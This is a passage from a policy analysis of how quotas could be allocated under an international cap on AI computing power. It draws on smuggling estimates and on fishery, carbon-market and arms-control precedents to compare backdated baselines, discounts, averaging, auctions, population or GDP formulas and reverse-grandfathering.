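Koopmanschap and Barten start from an Epoch AI total of 20.2 million, which they describe as chips but which matches Epoch AI's figure in H100-equivalents. Of these, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million belong to Chinese buyers as a group and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for.

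Some of the million H100-equivalents that investigators cannot trace may not exist. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the organization found it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had added about 1 million H100-equivalents to the category for other owners. An honest counting error can therefore be as large as the whole untraced amount.

The best current estimate, from Epoch AI, is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. The first adds up alleged cases of diversion, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's black market by the amount each probably sells, which gives about 700,000.

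Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10 and 80 per cent of it. For the same known cases, the estimated total is eight times as high at 10 per cent as at 80 per cent.

Other estimates are somewhat lower, but their ranges overlap. ChinaTalk's is 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Their evidence included 132 online listings that implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s (CNAS, 2025). ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the think tank's work, so the agreement between these estimates is weaker support than it looks.

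Later evidence suggests the true figure could be above Epoch AI's central estimate. Grunewald relays a report that a single network moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, more than the roughly 157,000 in all of Epoch AI's alleged diversion cases, though the two may overlap. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That description is defensible globally, since smuggled chips make up about 3 per cent of the world's computing power, but they would make up roughly a third of China's.

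Including chips that Chinese companies obtained in breach of American law would raise China's quota under an ownership rule from about 1.1 million H100-equivalents to 1.8 million (1.4 to 2.7 million across Epoch AI's range). China would have to declare those chips to claim the quota, and the United States would have to agree to reward the breach. Some of the chips may also still be on the books of the companies that first bought them, so two countries could each receive quota for the same chip unless the register listed serial numbers.

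## Would a backdated baseline stop the rush?

A past baseline date would remove the incentive to buy AI chips for a larger quota, but only if buyers believed the date would not move. That belief would be hard to sustain because the world's stock of AI chips grows so fast that a date one year back would exclude about three fifths of it, and parties that built late would push for a later date.

### What a past date changes

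Suppose again that A, B and C hold 60, 30 and 10 units of computing power. They announce a cap of 100 units and base the quotas on what each held the day before. B then buys 30 more units. If the quotas were based on holdings after the purchase, B's quota would rise to about 46. With the backdated baseline, the quotas stay at 60, 30 and 10, so B owns 60 units but may run only 30.

In the purchase condition, p was the probability that a quota would come into force with a baseline date that counted the new chip. If the baseline is a fixed past date, p is zero for any chip bought after it, so the expected gain from quota is zero, however much a unit of quota might be worth. These chips may be worth less than they would be without a cap, because their owner might have to leave them idle. Even a cloud company with customers waiting and no interest in quotas might buy fewer chips, which supporters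 of a cap might welcome.

Chips bought after a backdated baseline would not count toward a quota, but parties would still be tempted to falsely claim earlier purchases. The count would therefore depend on records that date each purchase.

### Nash's account of retrospective allocation

In *Allocation and Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Nash (2009) calls backdating the baseline "retrospective allocation". People can't adjust their behaviour to win more quota if they don't know that they are competing for it or what will count.

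Nash calls an allocation retrospective if people could not be certain, when they acted, that their actions would affect their share. They may have had no idea that a limit was coming, or they may have expected one without knowing which years would count toward their share. In the second case a firm can still buy early, but it is speculating that those purchases will count. Ordinary business also continues. Fishers who have never heard of quotas, for example, still fish for the market price, so their catches show who actually used the fishery.

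The quotas for halibut and sablefish off Alaska used a backdated baseline. Regulators published the rules in November 1993, but only owners and lessees of vessels that had landed these fish in 1988, 1989 or 1990 qualified, and the size of each quota depended on landings from 1984 to 1990. The regional fishery council said a later cut-off would have attracted new boats and encouraged "extreme fishing methods". A federal appeals court upheld the cut-off in 1996, agreeing that people would otherwise have invested in boats just to get quota when the fishery already had too many boats.

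Nash does not expect surprise to work forever. After a few such allocations, at least the more sophisticated firms will anticipate the next one. They may then guess which years will count and act on the guess, or lobby for years that suit them. They often have time to do both, because years can pass between the first serious proposal and the final rule. If regulators always used the three years before a proposal, firms would start racing earlier.

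The criteria therefore have to keep changing in ways that firms can't predict. Nash calls this "constrained randomness", because the criteria must still reward something worthwhile. One fishery might count the three years just before its quotas begin, and another a five-year period that ended three years earlier. Firms would still have some incentive to fish more, because a firm that knows some of the next ten years will count, but not which, can fish hard in all ten if it can afford to.

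The baseline for a first compute cap would be harder to predict than those in Nash's repeated allocations, because buyers would have no earlier chip quotas to learn from. They could still learn from other industries, where regulators such as EPA have left the latest years out of the baseline. But predicting the date matters only for purchases made before the announcement. Once the parties have published a past date, buying more chips would not increase anyone's quota, even though everyone could know the date.

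### Can anyone still be surprised?

Costello and Grainger doubt that look-back periods, their name for backdated baselines, still work. They think it is next to impossible to find an unregulated resource whose users are all unaware that a market might come. If they are right, any past period might include some quota-seeking. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The benefits of flipping environmental market rules* (2023), Grainger says environmental markets have become "familiar and popular, which has created anticipation".

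So far, this objection applies only weakly to chips. Miotti and Wasil published their draft treaty in 2023, so a far-sighted buyer could have expected some limit on computing power since then. But none of the published proposals discussed earlier includes quotas based on chip holdings, so few of the chips sold by late 2026 are likely to have been bought with a quota in mind. A negotiator who insisted on a date before anyone had proposed a cap would have to go back to about 2023, when the world had about 4 per cent of the computing power projected for the end of 2026.

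Another objection to a backdated baseline is that regulators may have no record of past use. For example, they can't base a farmer's water rights on pumping that no meter recorded. Past chip holdings should be easier to reconstruct, at least roughly, from sellers' records.

Costello and Grainger also point out that policymakers often ignore the advice to use old data. They cite the first phase of the EU carbon market, but a stronger example is Germany's later decision to count the market's first year, against the Commission's advice. The Alaskan regulators did follow the advice, so governments can choose an old date and keep to it, but they may not want to.

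### How much of the stock a past date ignores

These objections apply to any resource. Chips have an additional problem, which is that most of them are new. Suppose the world's stock of computing power grows by a factor g each year and nobody retires any chips. If the stock is S today, it was S/g^T when T years had yet to pass. The rest has arrived since, so

share of the stock acquired in the last T years = 1 − g^(−T).

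If computing capacity doubles every year, half of it is less than a year old, and if it triples, two thirds is. Epoch AI estimates that capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, which would put the share between half and two thirds.

| How far back the baseline date lies | Stock ignored if g = 2 | Stock ignored if g = 2.6 | Stock ignored if g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16% | 21% | 24% |
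| 6 months | 29% | 38% | 42% |
| 1 year | 50% | 62% | 67% |
| 2 years | 75% | 85% | 89% |

Sales figures lead to nearly the same result. Of the 53 million H100-equivalents projected to be sold by the end of 2026, about 62 per cent would be sold in 2026 and 87 per cent in 2025 and 2026 combined. Retirements would raise the recent share slightly, because older chips go out of use first. Epoch AI expects retirements to have only a small effect on the total.

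Regulators of slow-growing industries don't have this problem. In the EU carbon market, a two-year-old baseline would have missed at most about 4 per cent of current emissions.

How much the ignored chips matter depends on how the parties set the cap. If they froze computing power at its level a year ago, they would together have to switch off 62 per cent of their present capacity. If they set the cap at today's total and used last year's holdings only to divide it, nobody would have to switch off anything on average. In that case

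quota ÷ present holdings = g ÷ gᵢ,

where g is now the growth of the whole stock since the baseline date and gᵢ is the growth of one party's holdings. A party that grew exactly as fast as the world gets a quota equal to what it holds. One that grew twice as fast gets half.

### Who would lose, and would they sign?

A backdated baseline would hurt fast-growing AI developers if the quotas went to the firms that use the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, a factor of about 4.5. The world's stock tripled that year. With a cap equal to the world total at the end of 2025 and a baseline one year earlier, OpenAI would have received quota for about two thirds of what it was using. A baseline two years earlier would have left it with about 60 per cent, since its growth in 2024 was only a little faster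 than the world's.

If the quotas went to owners instead, the largest American cloud companies would lose less. According to Epoch AI, the top five's share of the world's computing power rose by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025. Under a cap of 20 million H100-equivalents, using the earlier date would have reduced their quotas by about 1.6 million, or 11 per cent of their holdings.

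It is harder to tell how backdating would affect the balance between the United States and China. The American share of computing power sold since 2022 was 72 per cent by mid-2026. Because the American share of new sales had been rising, the sales projection implies about 68 per cent at the end of 2025, so moving the date back to then would lower the American share by about four percentage points. But an earlier Epoch AI estimate put the share at about 75 per cent at the end of 2025, which would make the older date slightly better for the United States. An earlier date would more clearly help China, whose companies' share of the world's chips has fallen over time, according to Epoch AI.

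Countries that started late would lose the most. According to the think tank ORF Middle East, the Gulf states joined the expansion at scale only in 2025, when an Emirati fund helped finance OpenAI's Stargate data centres and the Saudi company HUMAIN committed to building on a similar scale. A hypothetical state might hold 10,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 500,000 two years later. If the cap equalled the projected total for the end of 2026 and the baseline were two years old, the state's quota would be about 76,000, so it would have to switch off 85 per cent of its chips.

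Such a state might sign anyway if refusing would leave it worse off. The Gulf's data centres depend on American chips and operators, as ORF Middle East points out, so Washington could make further supplies conditional on joining. A state that built late but made its own chips would be harder to persuade.

In the three-party example, suppose C's holdings grow from 10 to 30 units during a year of talks while A and B stay at 60 and 30. If the cap is the new total of 120 and is divided in proportion to holdings a year earlier, A gets 72 units, B gets 36 and C gets 12. C would have to switch off 18 units, while A and B could add 18 between them. C seems unlikely to accept that without something in return.

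The Kyoto Protocol shows one way to win agreement on a backdated baseline, which is to give countries different limits. Nash cites it as an international case of retrospective allocation, because countries negotiated it in 1997 but measured emission cuts from 1990. The limits included 92 per cent of 1990 emissions for the European Union, 100 per cent for Russia and 108 per cent for Australia. Russia's limit was far higher than it needed, since its emissions had collapsed with its economy after 1990. The United States, whose emissions had risen, signed the treaty but never ratified it, though it had other objections too.

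Parties to a compute cap could likewise keep an old baseline date and multiply C's quota by two. But if C expects its multiplier to depend on how many chips it has when the talks end, it again has a reason to buy more before then. To prevent this, the parties would have to base the multiplier on something else, such as population or an amount fixed at the start.

### Will the date hold?

Buying a chip after the baseline date can still be worthwhile if the buyer thinks the date will move. Let r be the chance that negotiators eventually pick a date after the purchase. The expected gain is then r times what it would be if the chip were sure to count toward the buyer's quota. The table uses the earlier example of a buyer with a fifth of all chips and accounts for the fall in a chip's resale value if a quota comes into force.

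| Chance of a quota | Net cost of the chip | Expected gain if the chip is sure to count | Chance of a later date at which buying breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7,200 | $8,000 | 90% |
| 50% | $12,000 | $40,000 | 30% |
| 90% | $16,800 | $72,000 | 23% |

When a quota is unlikely, even a doubtful baseline date can deter this purchase. The date must be more credible as agreement gets closer. The thresholds would be lower for a firm whose next chip nearly pays for itself, since it risks little by buying.

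A backdated baseline would also get harder to keep as talks went on. If talks set a baseline on their first day and lasted a year, most of the world's computing power would be newer than the baseline by the time they ended. Buyers' expectations could then be self-fulfilling. If most buyers expected the date to slip, they would buy more chips, and many more owners would have a reason to push for a later date than if buyers had expected it to hold and bought less.

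If the cap is fixed, some parties have a reason to defend the baseline date, because any quota one party gains from moving it comes from another. In the example, A and B would lose a combined 18 units if the parties counted C's new chips. If the cap instead equals total holdings on the baseline date, no party has this reason to defend the date, because moving it later lowers nobody's quota.

### Announcing the date before the talks

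Governments could announce at the outset that chips acquired after that day will not count toward quotas. Every chip held on that day would count, so nobody would have to give up chips they already had. The baseline would also include any chips that buyers had already bought to raise their quotas, but there are probably few of those yet. Nash mentions a similar proposal from the legal scholar Kyle Logue, who suggested that new tax laws should apply from the day someone proposes them in Congress, not the day they pass, because taxpayers otherwise rush to invest in between.

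American fishery councils make this kind of announcement regularly. They publish a "control date" and warn that fishing after it may not count toward future fishing rights. The warning does not bind them, and a court can order them to reconsider. Regulators of the Pacific whiting fishery announced a control date in 2003, but their quotas did not begin until 2011. A federal court ruled that year that they had not properly considered more recent catches. They reconsidered, kept the original catch years as the basis for quotas, and won on appeal in 2016. Fishers therefore had good reason to doubt the control date for more than a decade.

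Kyoto's baseline year was also expected by 1997, because the 1992 climate convention already used 1990 emissions as its reference point. An early joint statement by the United States and China could similarly establish an obvious baseline for chips, even without legal force. A statement by only one of them would carry less weight, because the other could dismiss it as an attempt to lock in an advantage.

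### Freezing purchases during the talks

If negotiators doubted that a backdated baseline would hold, they could agree to stop adding chips until they had settled the quotas. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with nuclear weapons in the Interim Agreement they signed in May 1972. They promised not to start building more fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July, and gave themselves five years to negotiate a permanent agreement. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 such launchers, including those under construction, and the United States with 1,054.

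The numbers frozen in 1972 did not become permanent quotas. The 1979 treaty set equal ceilings on total missile launchers and bombers, though it never formally entered into force. So an interim freeze doesn't have to fix the final shares. The 1972 agreement also didn't limit warheads, and both countries kept fitting several to each missile. Similarly, if a freeze counted chips but not their speed, owners would have a reason to replace old chips with faster ones.

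Five weeks' notice mattered little for missiles because nobody could plan and start many extra silos in that time, but buyers could take delivery of large numbers of finished chips. A chip freeze would therefore have to begin on the day governments announced it, or buyers would rush to stock up before it took effect.

A freeze on deliveries would also be far more disruptive than an announcement. Factories are projected to make nearly 3 million H100-equivalents a month in 2026, so a six-month freeze would leave more than 16 million in warehouses or force manufacturers to cut production. If the talks then failed, buyers could install the stored chips within months. The party with the most chips would have little reason to hurry the talks, since the freeze would protect its lead until deliveries resumed.

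Within one country, a freeze may be easier to defend legally. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe while planners wrote new rules did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. The case was about land, so it might not protect a government that stopped companies from installing chips they had already paid for.

### Drawing the date at random

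Another option is to name a period, such as the past twelve months, and pick the baseline date from it at random. This would apply Nash's constrained randomness. The closest working example is a type of auction that the blockchain network Polkadot began running in 2021. People bid for several days, then Polkadot randomly picked a moment from that period and gave the prize to whoever had been leading at that moment. A bid made at the last second was therefore likely to come too late to count.

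If the period is already over when governments announce it, picking a random date within it does nothing more to deter buying, because no new purchase could count on any of its dates. A random date helps when buyers know the period in advance, as they might if a ceiling rose in stages with a new count at each stage. If the period lasts a year, a chip bought nine months into it has a one-in-four chance of counting, so an expected gain of $8,000 falls to $2,000. If the chip's net cost is $6,000, only purchases in the first three months are profitable. Buyers can no longer wait until just before the count, so they have to hold the chip longer while it loses value.

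Averaging each party's share over the period works as well as picking a random date, with less risk. A party's expected share under a random date equals its average share, so a buyer that cares only about the expected result has the same incentive under both rules. But a random date could give a party like C, whose holdings tripled during the year, anything from a tenth to a quarter of the cap, and C might leave the agreement if it drew an early date. With an average, C would know its share before it signed.

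## Can late purchases be discounted, or the reward for buying removed?

Counting recently bought AI chips at less than full capacity would weaken the reward for buying early, though the discount would have to be steep because so much of the world's stock is new. Auctioning quotas or allocating them by population would remove the reward altogether. But either would hurt the largest holders far more than a discount would, and their participation matters most to a compute cap.

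### How large a discount stops the rush

Under a late-purchase discount, negotiators count each chip acquired shortly before the baseline date at a weight w between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 works like a backdated baseline. If few other chips fall under the discount, the expected gain from one more late chip is simply w times what it would otherwise be. Buying for quota therefore stops paying when

w < c ÷ undiscounted gain,

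where c is the chip's net cost. With a gain of $8,000 and a net cost of $2,000, the threshold is 0.25. If the chip's net cost were $6,000, a weight just below 0.75 would be enough.

Negotiators can't observe c, the net cost of an extra chip, which differs between buyers and can be close to zero for a firm's first extra chip. Any weight above zero on late purchases therefore leaves some reason to buy, but a lower weight reduces how many chips a firm buys. If a firm's net cost per extra chip rises steadily from zero as it buys more, a weight of 0.25 cuts its extra purchases to about a quarter of what they would be at full weight.

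In the three-party example, counting B's 30 extra units at half weight would bring the counted holdings of A, B and C to 60, 45 and 10. A cap of 100 would then give A about 52 units, B 39 and C 9. B would gain 9 units instead of 16. The gain falls by slightly less than half because half-counted chips also dilute B's existing claim less.

That small discrepancy becomes serious when everyone has been buying. Suppose the world's stock grew 2.6-fold in the year before the count, and every chip from that year gets a weight of 0.25. The counted total is then only 54 per cent of the real one. If the cap equals the real total, each counted unit brings 1.86 units of quota, so a late chip brings about 0.46 units rather than 0.25, before allowing for the dilution the buyer causes. To cut the expected gain from $8,000 to $2,000, negotiators would need a weight of about 0.11. Setting the cap at the counted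 total would avoid this, but the parties would then have to switch off 46 per cent of their capacity.

A discount also penalizes parties that were growing for reasons unrelated to the quota, though less than a backdated baseline does. When C grew from 10 units to 30 during a year of talks, a backdated baseline left it with only 12 units of a 120-unit cap. If new chips counted at half weight, C would get about 22 units and have to switch off 8 instead of 18.

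### Averages, cut-offs and best years

Averaging holdings over a period has a discount built into it. If the period runs from T₀ to T₁, a chip bought at time t and kept until the end counts for

(T₁ − t) ÷ (T₁ − T₀)

of its capacity. In a one-year period, a chip bought after three months counts for three quarters, and one bought a month before the end counts for a twelfth.

The reward therefore grows with the time a buyer holds the chip, and so does the cost. With a one-year average, the buyer of an idle $30,000 chip would have to hold it all year to gain the full $8,000, and would lose about $9,000, compared with $900 for buying a month before a single counting day. A chip that earned $3,000 during the year would still be worth buying, because the net loss would be $6,000. With a two-year average, that chip would no longer be worth buying, because the net loss would be about $9,300 for the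 same $8,000 gain.

Averaging, like a discount, works less well when the chip stock is growing rapidly. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold during the year, its average would be only 64 per cent of the final total. With a cap equal to that final total, a chip held all year would bring an expected gain of about $12,400, and even the idle chip would be profitable. Buyers who knew the averaging period in advance could also buy before it began, so their chips would count in full.

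A sharp cut-off date is simpler. American regulators used one for scallop fishing in the Federal Register's *Fisheries of the Northeastern United States; Atlantic Sea Scallop Fishery; Amendment 11* (2008). To qualify for an individual quota permit, a vessel with the right licence had to have landed at least 1,000 pounds of scallop meat in a fishing year between March 2000 and 1 November 2004. By the time the rule appeared, nobody could add to those landings. If buyers know the cut-off date in advance, though, they will rush to buy just before it.

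A cut-off also makes it very profitable to falsify a date by a day. Once the quota is certain, a counted chip in the example is worth $80,000, so backdating a delivery of 10,000 chips to before the cut-off would be worth $800 million. On a sliding scale that ran over a year, one day would be worth only about $220 a chip, or $2.2 million for the delivery. But inspectors would have to date every chip bought during the year, not just those delivered near a cut-off.

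Regulators sometimes average only a company's best years, as the EPA did for refrigerants, which only partly limits the effect of a one-year spike. Suppose a company imports 10 tonnes in each of eight years and 40 tonnes in a ninth. Its nine-year average is 13.3 tonnes, but the average of its best three years is 20. A company can even raise its best-three average without importing more in total. If it usually imports 10 tonnes a year but imports 20 one year and nothing the next, its nine-year average stays at 10, while its best-three average rises to 13.3.

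Basing quotas on each party's best years would suit chips even less, because chips last and can be resold. One party could count chips in its best year and then sell them to another party, which would count them again. In a market that more than doubles every year, almost every party's best years are also its latest, so the rule would leave out the older, smaller figures that would otherwise limit a rush.

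### When later quotas follow later holdings

A baseline that deters buying before the first count may do little if negotiators plan to count again. Sterner and Muller (2007), in *Output and abatement effects of allocation readjustment in permit trade*, call this updating, and reserve the word grandfathering for a base year that stays fixed for the life of a programme. They model a firm that chooses its output, its inputs and its efforts to cut pollution over several periods. If next period's free allowances depend on this period's emissions, the real cost of emitting one more tonne is

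pₜ − α × pₜ₊₁ ÷ (1 + r),

where pₜ is the price of an allowance now, pₜ₊₁ is its price next period, α is the number of future allowances that one tonne brings, and r is the discount rate. At a steady price of €20, with α at 0.9 and r at 5 per cent, the tonne costs the firm less than €3. If the firm expects the price to reach €25, it makes money by polluting more.

A strictly enforced cap stops total emissions from rising. Sterner and Muller explain that firms would instead bid up the price of allowances until it was worth cutting emissions again. Rosendahl, in *Incentives and quota prices in an emission trading scheme with updating*, finds that this price would probably be several times the cost of cutting the last tonne, unless regulators auctioned a significant share of the allowances or gave them out as lump sums. With the figures above and a steady price, it would be seven times that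 cost, or 1.75 times if regulators auctioned half of the allowances, which would lower α to 0.45.

The parties to a compute cap would have to decide which chips to include in a second count. If it included every chip a party owned, parties would have a reason to keep buying chips they were not allowed to run. If it included only running chips, an idle chip would not add to its owner's quota, but parties that could trade quota would bid for it partly to have more chips running when the inspectors returned.

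Delaying updating would weaken the reward for buying chips. Åhman and colleagues proposed a ten-year rule for the EU carbon market, under which a plant's allowances would depend on what it did ten years earlier. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a ten-year delay reduces the value of a reward by about 60 per cent. But few chips will be in use for that long, and at recent growth rates the world's stock would be about 14,000 times larger by then. A two-year lag is more realistic. By itself it would reduce the reward by only 17 per cent, but the reduction would be about 60 per cent if the value of quota also fell by 30 per cent a year as computing got cheaper.

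American farm subsidies provide some evidence on how people respond when they expect an update. Some payments depended on how many acres a farmer had planted in the past, and a 2002 law let farmers replace their old figures with newer ones. Farmers who expected another chance to update had a reason to plant more of the subsidised crops. Hendricks and Sumner, in *The Effects of Policy Expectations on Crop Supply*, cite a survey by Coble, Miller and Hudson in which farmers in Iowa and Mississippi put the chance of another update at 40 per cent on average. Only about 4 per cent of the Iowa farmers said they had changed their planting because of this possibility, compared with about 10 per cent of soybean growers and 16 per cent of cotton growers in Mississippi.

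Estimates of the effect on corn range from small to moderate. In a model by Bhaskar and Beghin, corn acreage increases by up to 6.25 per cent. Hendricks and Sumner estimate a smaller increase, because a farmer who planted more corn usually planted fewer soybeans and so gave up future soybean payments. Chip buyers face no such trade-off, since spending on buildings or staff earns no quota. The weak response in Iowa is therefore only limited evidence that a chip quota wouldn't set off a rush to buy.

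### Auctions

If governments auctioned the whole quota, nobody would get more of it for having bought chips. In Costello and Grainger's model, firms that expect an auction behave beforehand exactly as they would if they expected no market. Chip buyers might be more cautious, since they might not win quota for their chips.

An auction would make large holders pay for something they now do freely. At an illustrative $10,000 a year per unit, a cap of 20 million H100-equivalents would raise up to $200 billion a year, and American chip users would pay most of it. In an auction among states, there is no world treasury to receive the money. If the parties shared the revenue in proportion to past holdings, each chip would again bring its owner's country a reward, this time in cash. An auction is easier inside one country, where the government can keep the proceeds or use them to cut other taxes.

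Åhman and colleagues argue that free allocation often pays firms far more than the cap costs them. If the cost of cutting emissions rises steadily from zero and the cap requires a 5 per cent cut, the allowances for the remaining 95 per cent are worth 38 times as much as the cuts cost. The same calculation applies to chips if owners switch off their least valuable ones first. So if AI companies could pass the price of quota on to customers, governments could auction most of the quota under a loose cap and still compensate owners for their idle chips. If the cap halved computing power, the quota would be worth only twice what owners lost, and compensating them would take half of it.

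Anderson, Arnason and Libecap (2011) argue against auctions in *Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management*. They say that fishers create much of a fishery's value by finding and improving stocks, and that free rights encourage this investment by raising its expected return. A company that built data centres early could make the same argument. But supporters of a compute cap see extra investment in chips before it takes effect as the problem, so for them the argument counts against grandfathering.

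Bidders could also game an auction. A rich company might buy quota to keep it from a rival, though limits on how much one bidder can buy would help. A government might also secretly refund its own companies' bids, which would be hard to prove.

### Population, output and mixed formulas

Dividing the quota by population would also end any reward for buying chips, but it would redistribute computing power on an enormous scale. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and hosts roughly 14 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Its quota under a cap of 20 million would be about 0.8 million. China, with about 17 per cent of the world's people, would get 3.4 million, roughly three times what its companies were known to own.

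Shares based on gross domestic product (GDP) would be better for the United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's output. It would get around 5 million units, and would have to switch off almost two thirds of its chips or buy quota for them. At $10,000 a unit, buying the 9 million units it lacked would cost $90 billion a year. India would get about 3.6 million units by population but only 0.7 million by GDP.

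A government can't do much to inflate its population figure before a deadline, and exaggerating GDP by a few per cent would bring only a few per cent more quota. It would gain far more by choosing the formula. For example, if negotiators adjusted GDP for local prices, China's share would overtake America's. Companies have no population, so a similar rule for them would have to use something like customers or revenue. Companies could inflate those with fake accounts or by paying one another for services in a circle.

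A hybrid formula can tie only a small part of the quota to holdings. If that part is a quarter of the total, an extra chip brings a quarter of the usual gain, and the threshold is the same as for a discount weight of 0.25. If the parties in the three-party example divided the other three quarters equally, their quotas would be 40, 32.5 and 27.5. B would then gain only 4 units of quota by buying 30 more units, instead of 16. But A would lose 20 units just by accepting the formula. A would do much better if the fixed part followed holdings on a past date, though B and C would then have less reason to agree.

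Negotiators could also begin with grandfathering and phase it out. C2ES's *Congressional Policy Brief* (2008) notes that several American carbon proposals started with a mixture of free and auctioned allowances and raised the auctioned share over time. Sterner and Muller favour announcing a gradual move to auctions for the EU market. The speed of the phase-out matters a great deal. Åhman and colleagues point out that the Bush administration's "Clear Skies" plan for other air pollutants would originally have taken 50 years to reach full auctioning.

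Suppose the free quota for chips shrank in equal yearly steps and disappeared after ten years. A right worth $100,000 if permanent would be worth about $39,000, and the expected gain from an extra chip would fall from $8,000 to about $3,100. Large holders might accept this more readily than an immediate auction because they would lose nothing in the first year. But they would also have ten years to lobby for an extension, and a buyer who expected them to succeed would expect to gain more than $3,100 from an extra chip.

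### Reverse-grandfathering

Costello and Grainger propose replacing the reward with a penalty. Reverse-grandfathering gives every firm a lump sum but makes θ, the reward for each unit of past emissions, negative, so firms that emit less before the market opens get more free rights afterwards. The ideal value is

θ = −τ* ÷ (δ × ω),

where, as before, τ* is the price of a right, δ the discount factor and ω the probability that the market comes. A firm that expects this rule loses τ*, in expected present value, on each extra unit it emits. It therefore behaves as though it already had to pay for its emissions, even though no regulation is in force.

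In the simulated market for high-seas fishing, τ* is $594 a tonne and the market is certain to be created, so the ideal penalty is $660 a tonne. If the market had only a one-in-ten chance of being created, the penalty would have to be $6,600 a tonne, more than four times the price of the fish. Reverse-grandfathering is therefore hardest to use while a cap is still unlikely.

Even if the market is certain to be created, the ideal penalty fails because firms can refuse the free rights and buy all they need at the market price. With no lump sum, all 4,898 fishing firms would refuse and keep fishing as before. A lump sum of $450,000 each would persuade about 60 per cent to take part. Costello and Grainger then searched for the best rule under which the free rights were worth exactly as much as the whole market. That rule combined a lump sum of $809,000 with a penalty of $300 for each tonne caught,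 so a vessel that caught 1,000 tonnes would get rights worth $509,000 and one that caught 2,000 would get $209,000. According to the model's formulas, a vessel that would normally catch more than about 3,000 tonnes would do better to refuse.

Despite the refusals, firms fish less before the market opens. The fish stock is 19 per cent larger than it would be if nobody expected regulation, and yearly profits rise from $3.6 billion to $4.1 billion. Opening the market at once would raise them to $4.8 billion. About 81 per cent of the firms would prefer this market to no regulation at all. The other 19 per cent are the most productive, and Costello and Grainger concede these firms might have enough political influence to block it.

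A lump sum also attracts newcomers. In the simulation they make little difference, because the least productive vessels catch few fish. But only the 4,898 firms in the data can enter or leave, so the simulation doesn't test what would happen if thousands of people registered a boat to collect $809,000. Under a similar rule for AI companies, a shell company with a single chip would get one of the largest free quotas. The danger is much smaller among states, because it is hard to found a new country.

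A fishing firm that turns down its free rights, however, still has to buy rights once the market opens, while a state that rejects a treaty isn't bound by the cap at all. In *Postmodern International Fisheries Law, or We Are All Coastal States Now*, Serdy (2011) describes how states' freedom to stay out of agreements on high-seas fishing makes even the states that join less willing to restrain themselves.

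Reducing quotas for larger chip holdings would discourage buying, but it would also give the largest holders the most reason to stay out of the agreement. Suppose A, B and C hold 60, 30 and 10 units and divide a cap of 100. Each gets the same lump sum, minus a quarter of a unit for each unit it holds, so their quotas would be about 27, 34 and 39. If B bought 30 more units, its quota would fall by 5. But A would have to switch off more than half of its units.

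Reverse-grandfathering would also change how parties cheat, because they would have a reason to hide chips before the count, rent them if only owned chips counted, or ask suppliers to deliver the day after the count. Hiding chips would help a party both obtain a larger quota and exceed it later.

### Comparing the remedies

The table's ratings for large holders, such as the United States or A, are inferred from the quota they would lose under each rule.

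| Remedy | Effect on buying for quota | Data needed | Acceptability to large holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdated baseline | Removes the reward if buyers believe the date will hold | Holdings on a past date | High for early builders, low for recent ones |
| Late-purchase discount | Reduces the reward, but less than the weight suggests in a fast-growing market | Purchase dates of recent chips | Fairly high |
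| Average over a period | Greatly reduces the reward for last-minute buying | Several counts, or purchase dates | Fairly high |
| Repeated updating | Keeps the reward alive at every count | A new count each time | High for those that expect to keep growing |
| Auction | Removes the reward, unless revenue follows holdings | No past holdings | Low, unless they get much of the revenue |
| Population or GDP shares | Removes the reward | Official statistics | Very low for population, low for GDP |
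| Small holdings component | Reduces the reward in proportion to that component | A count of chips, plus data for the rest of the formula | Depends on how the parties divide the rest |
| Phase-out of free quota | Reduces the reward, more so if the phase-out is fast | One count of chips | Moderate |
| Reverse-grandfathering | Turns the reward into a penalty | A count that finds hidden chips | Very low |
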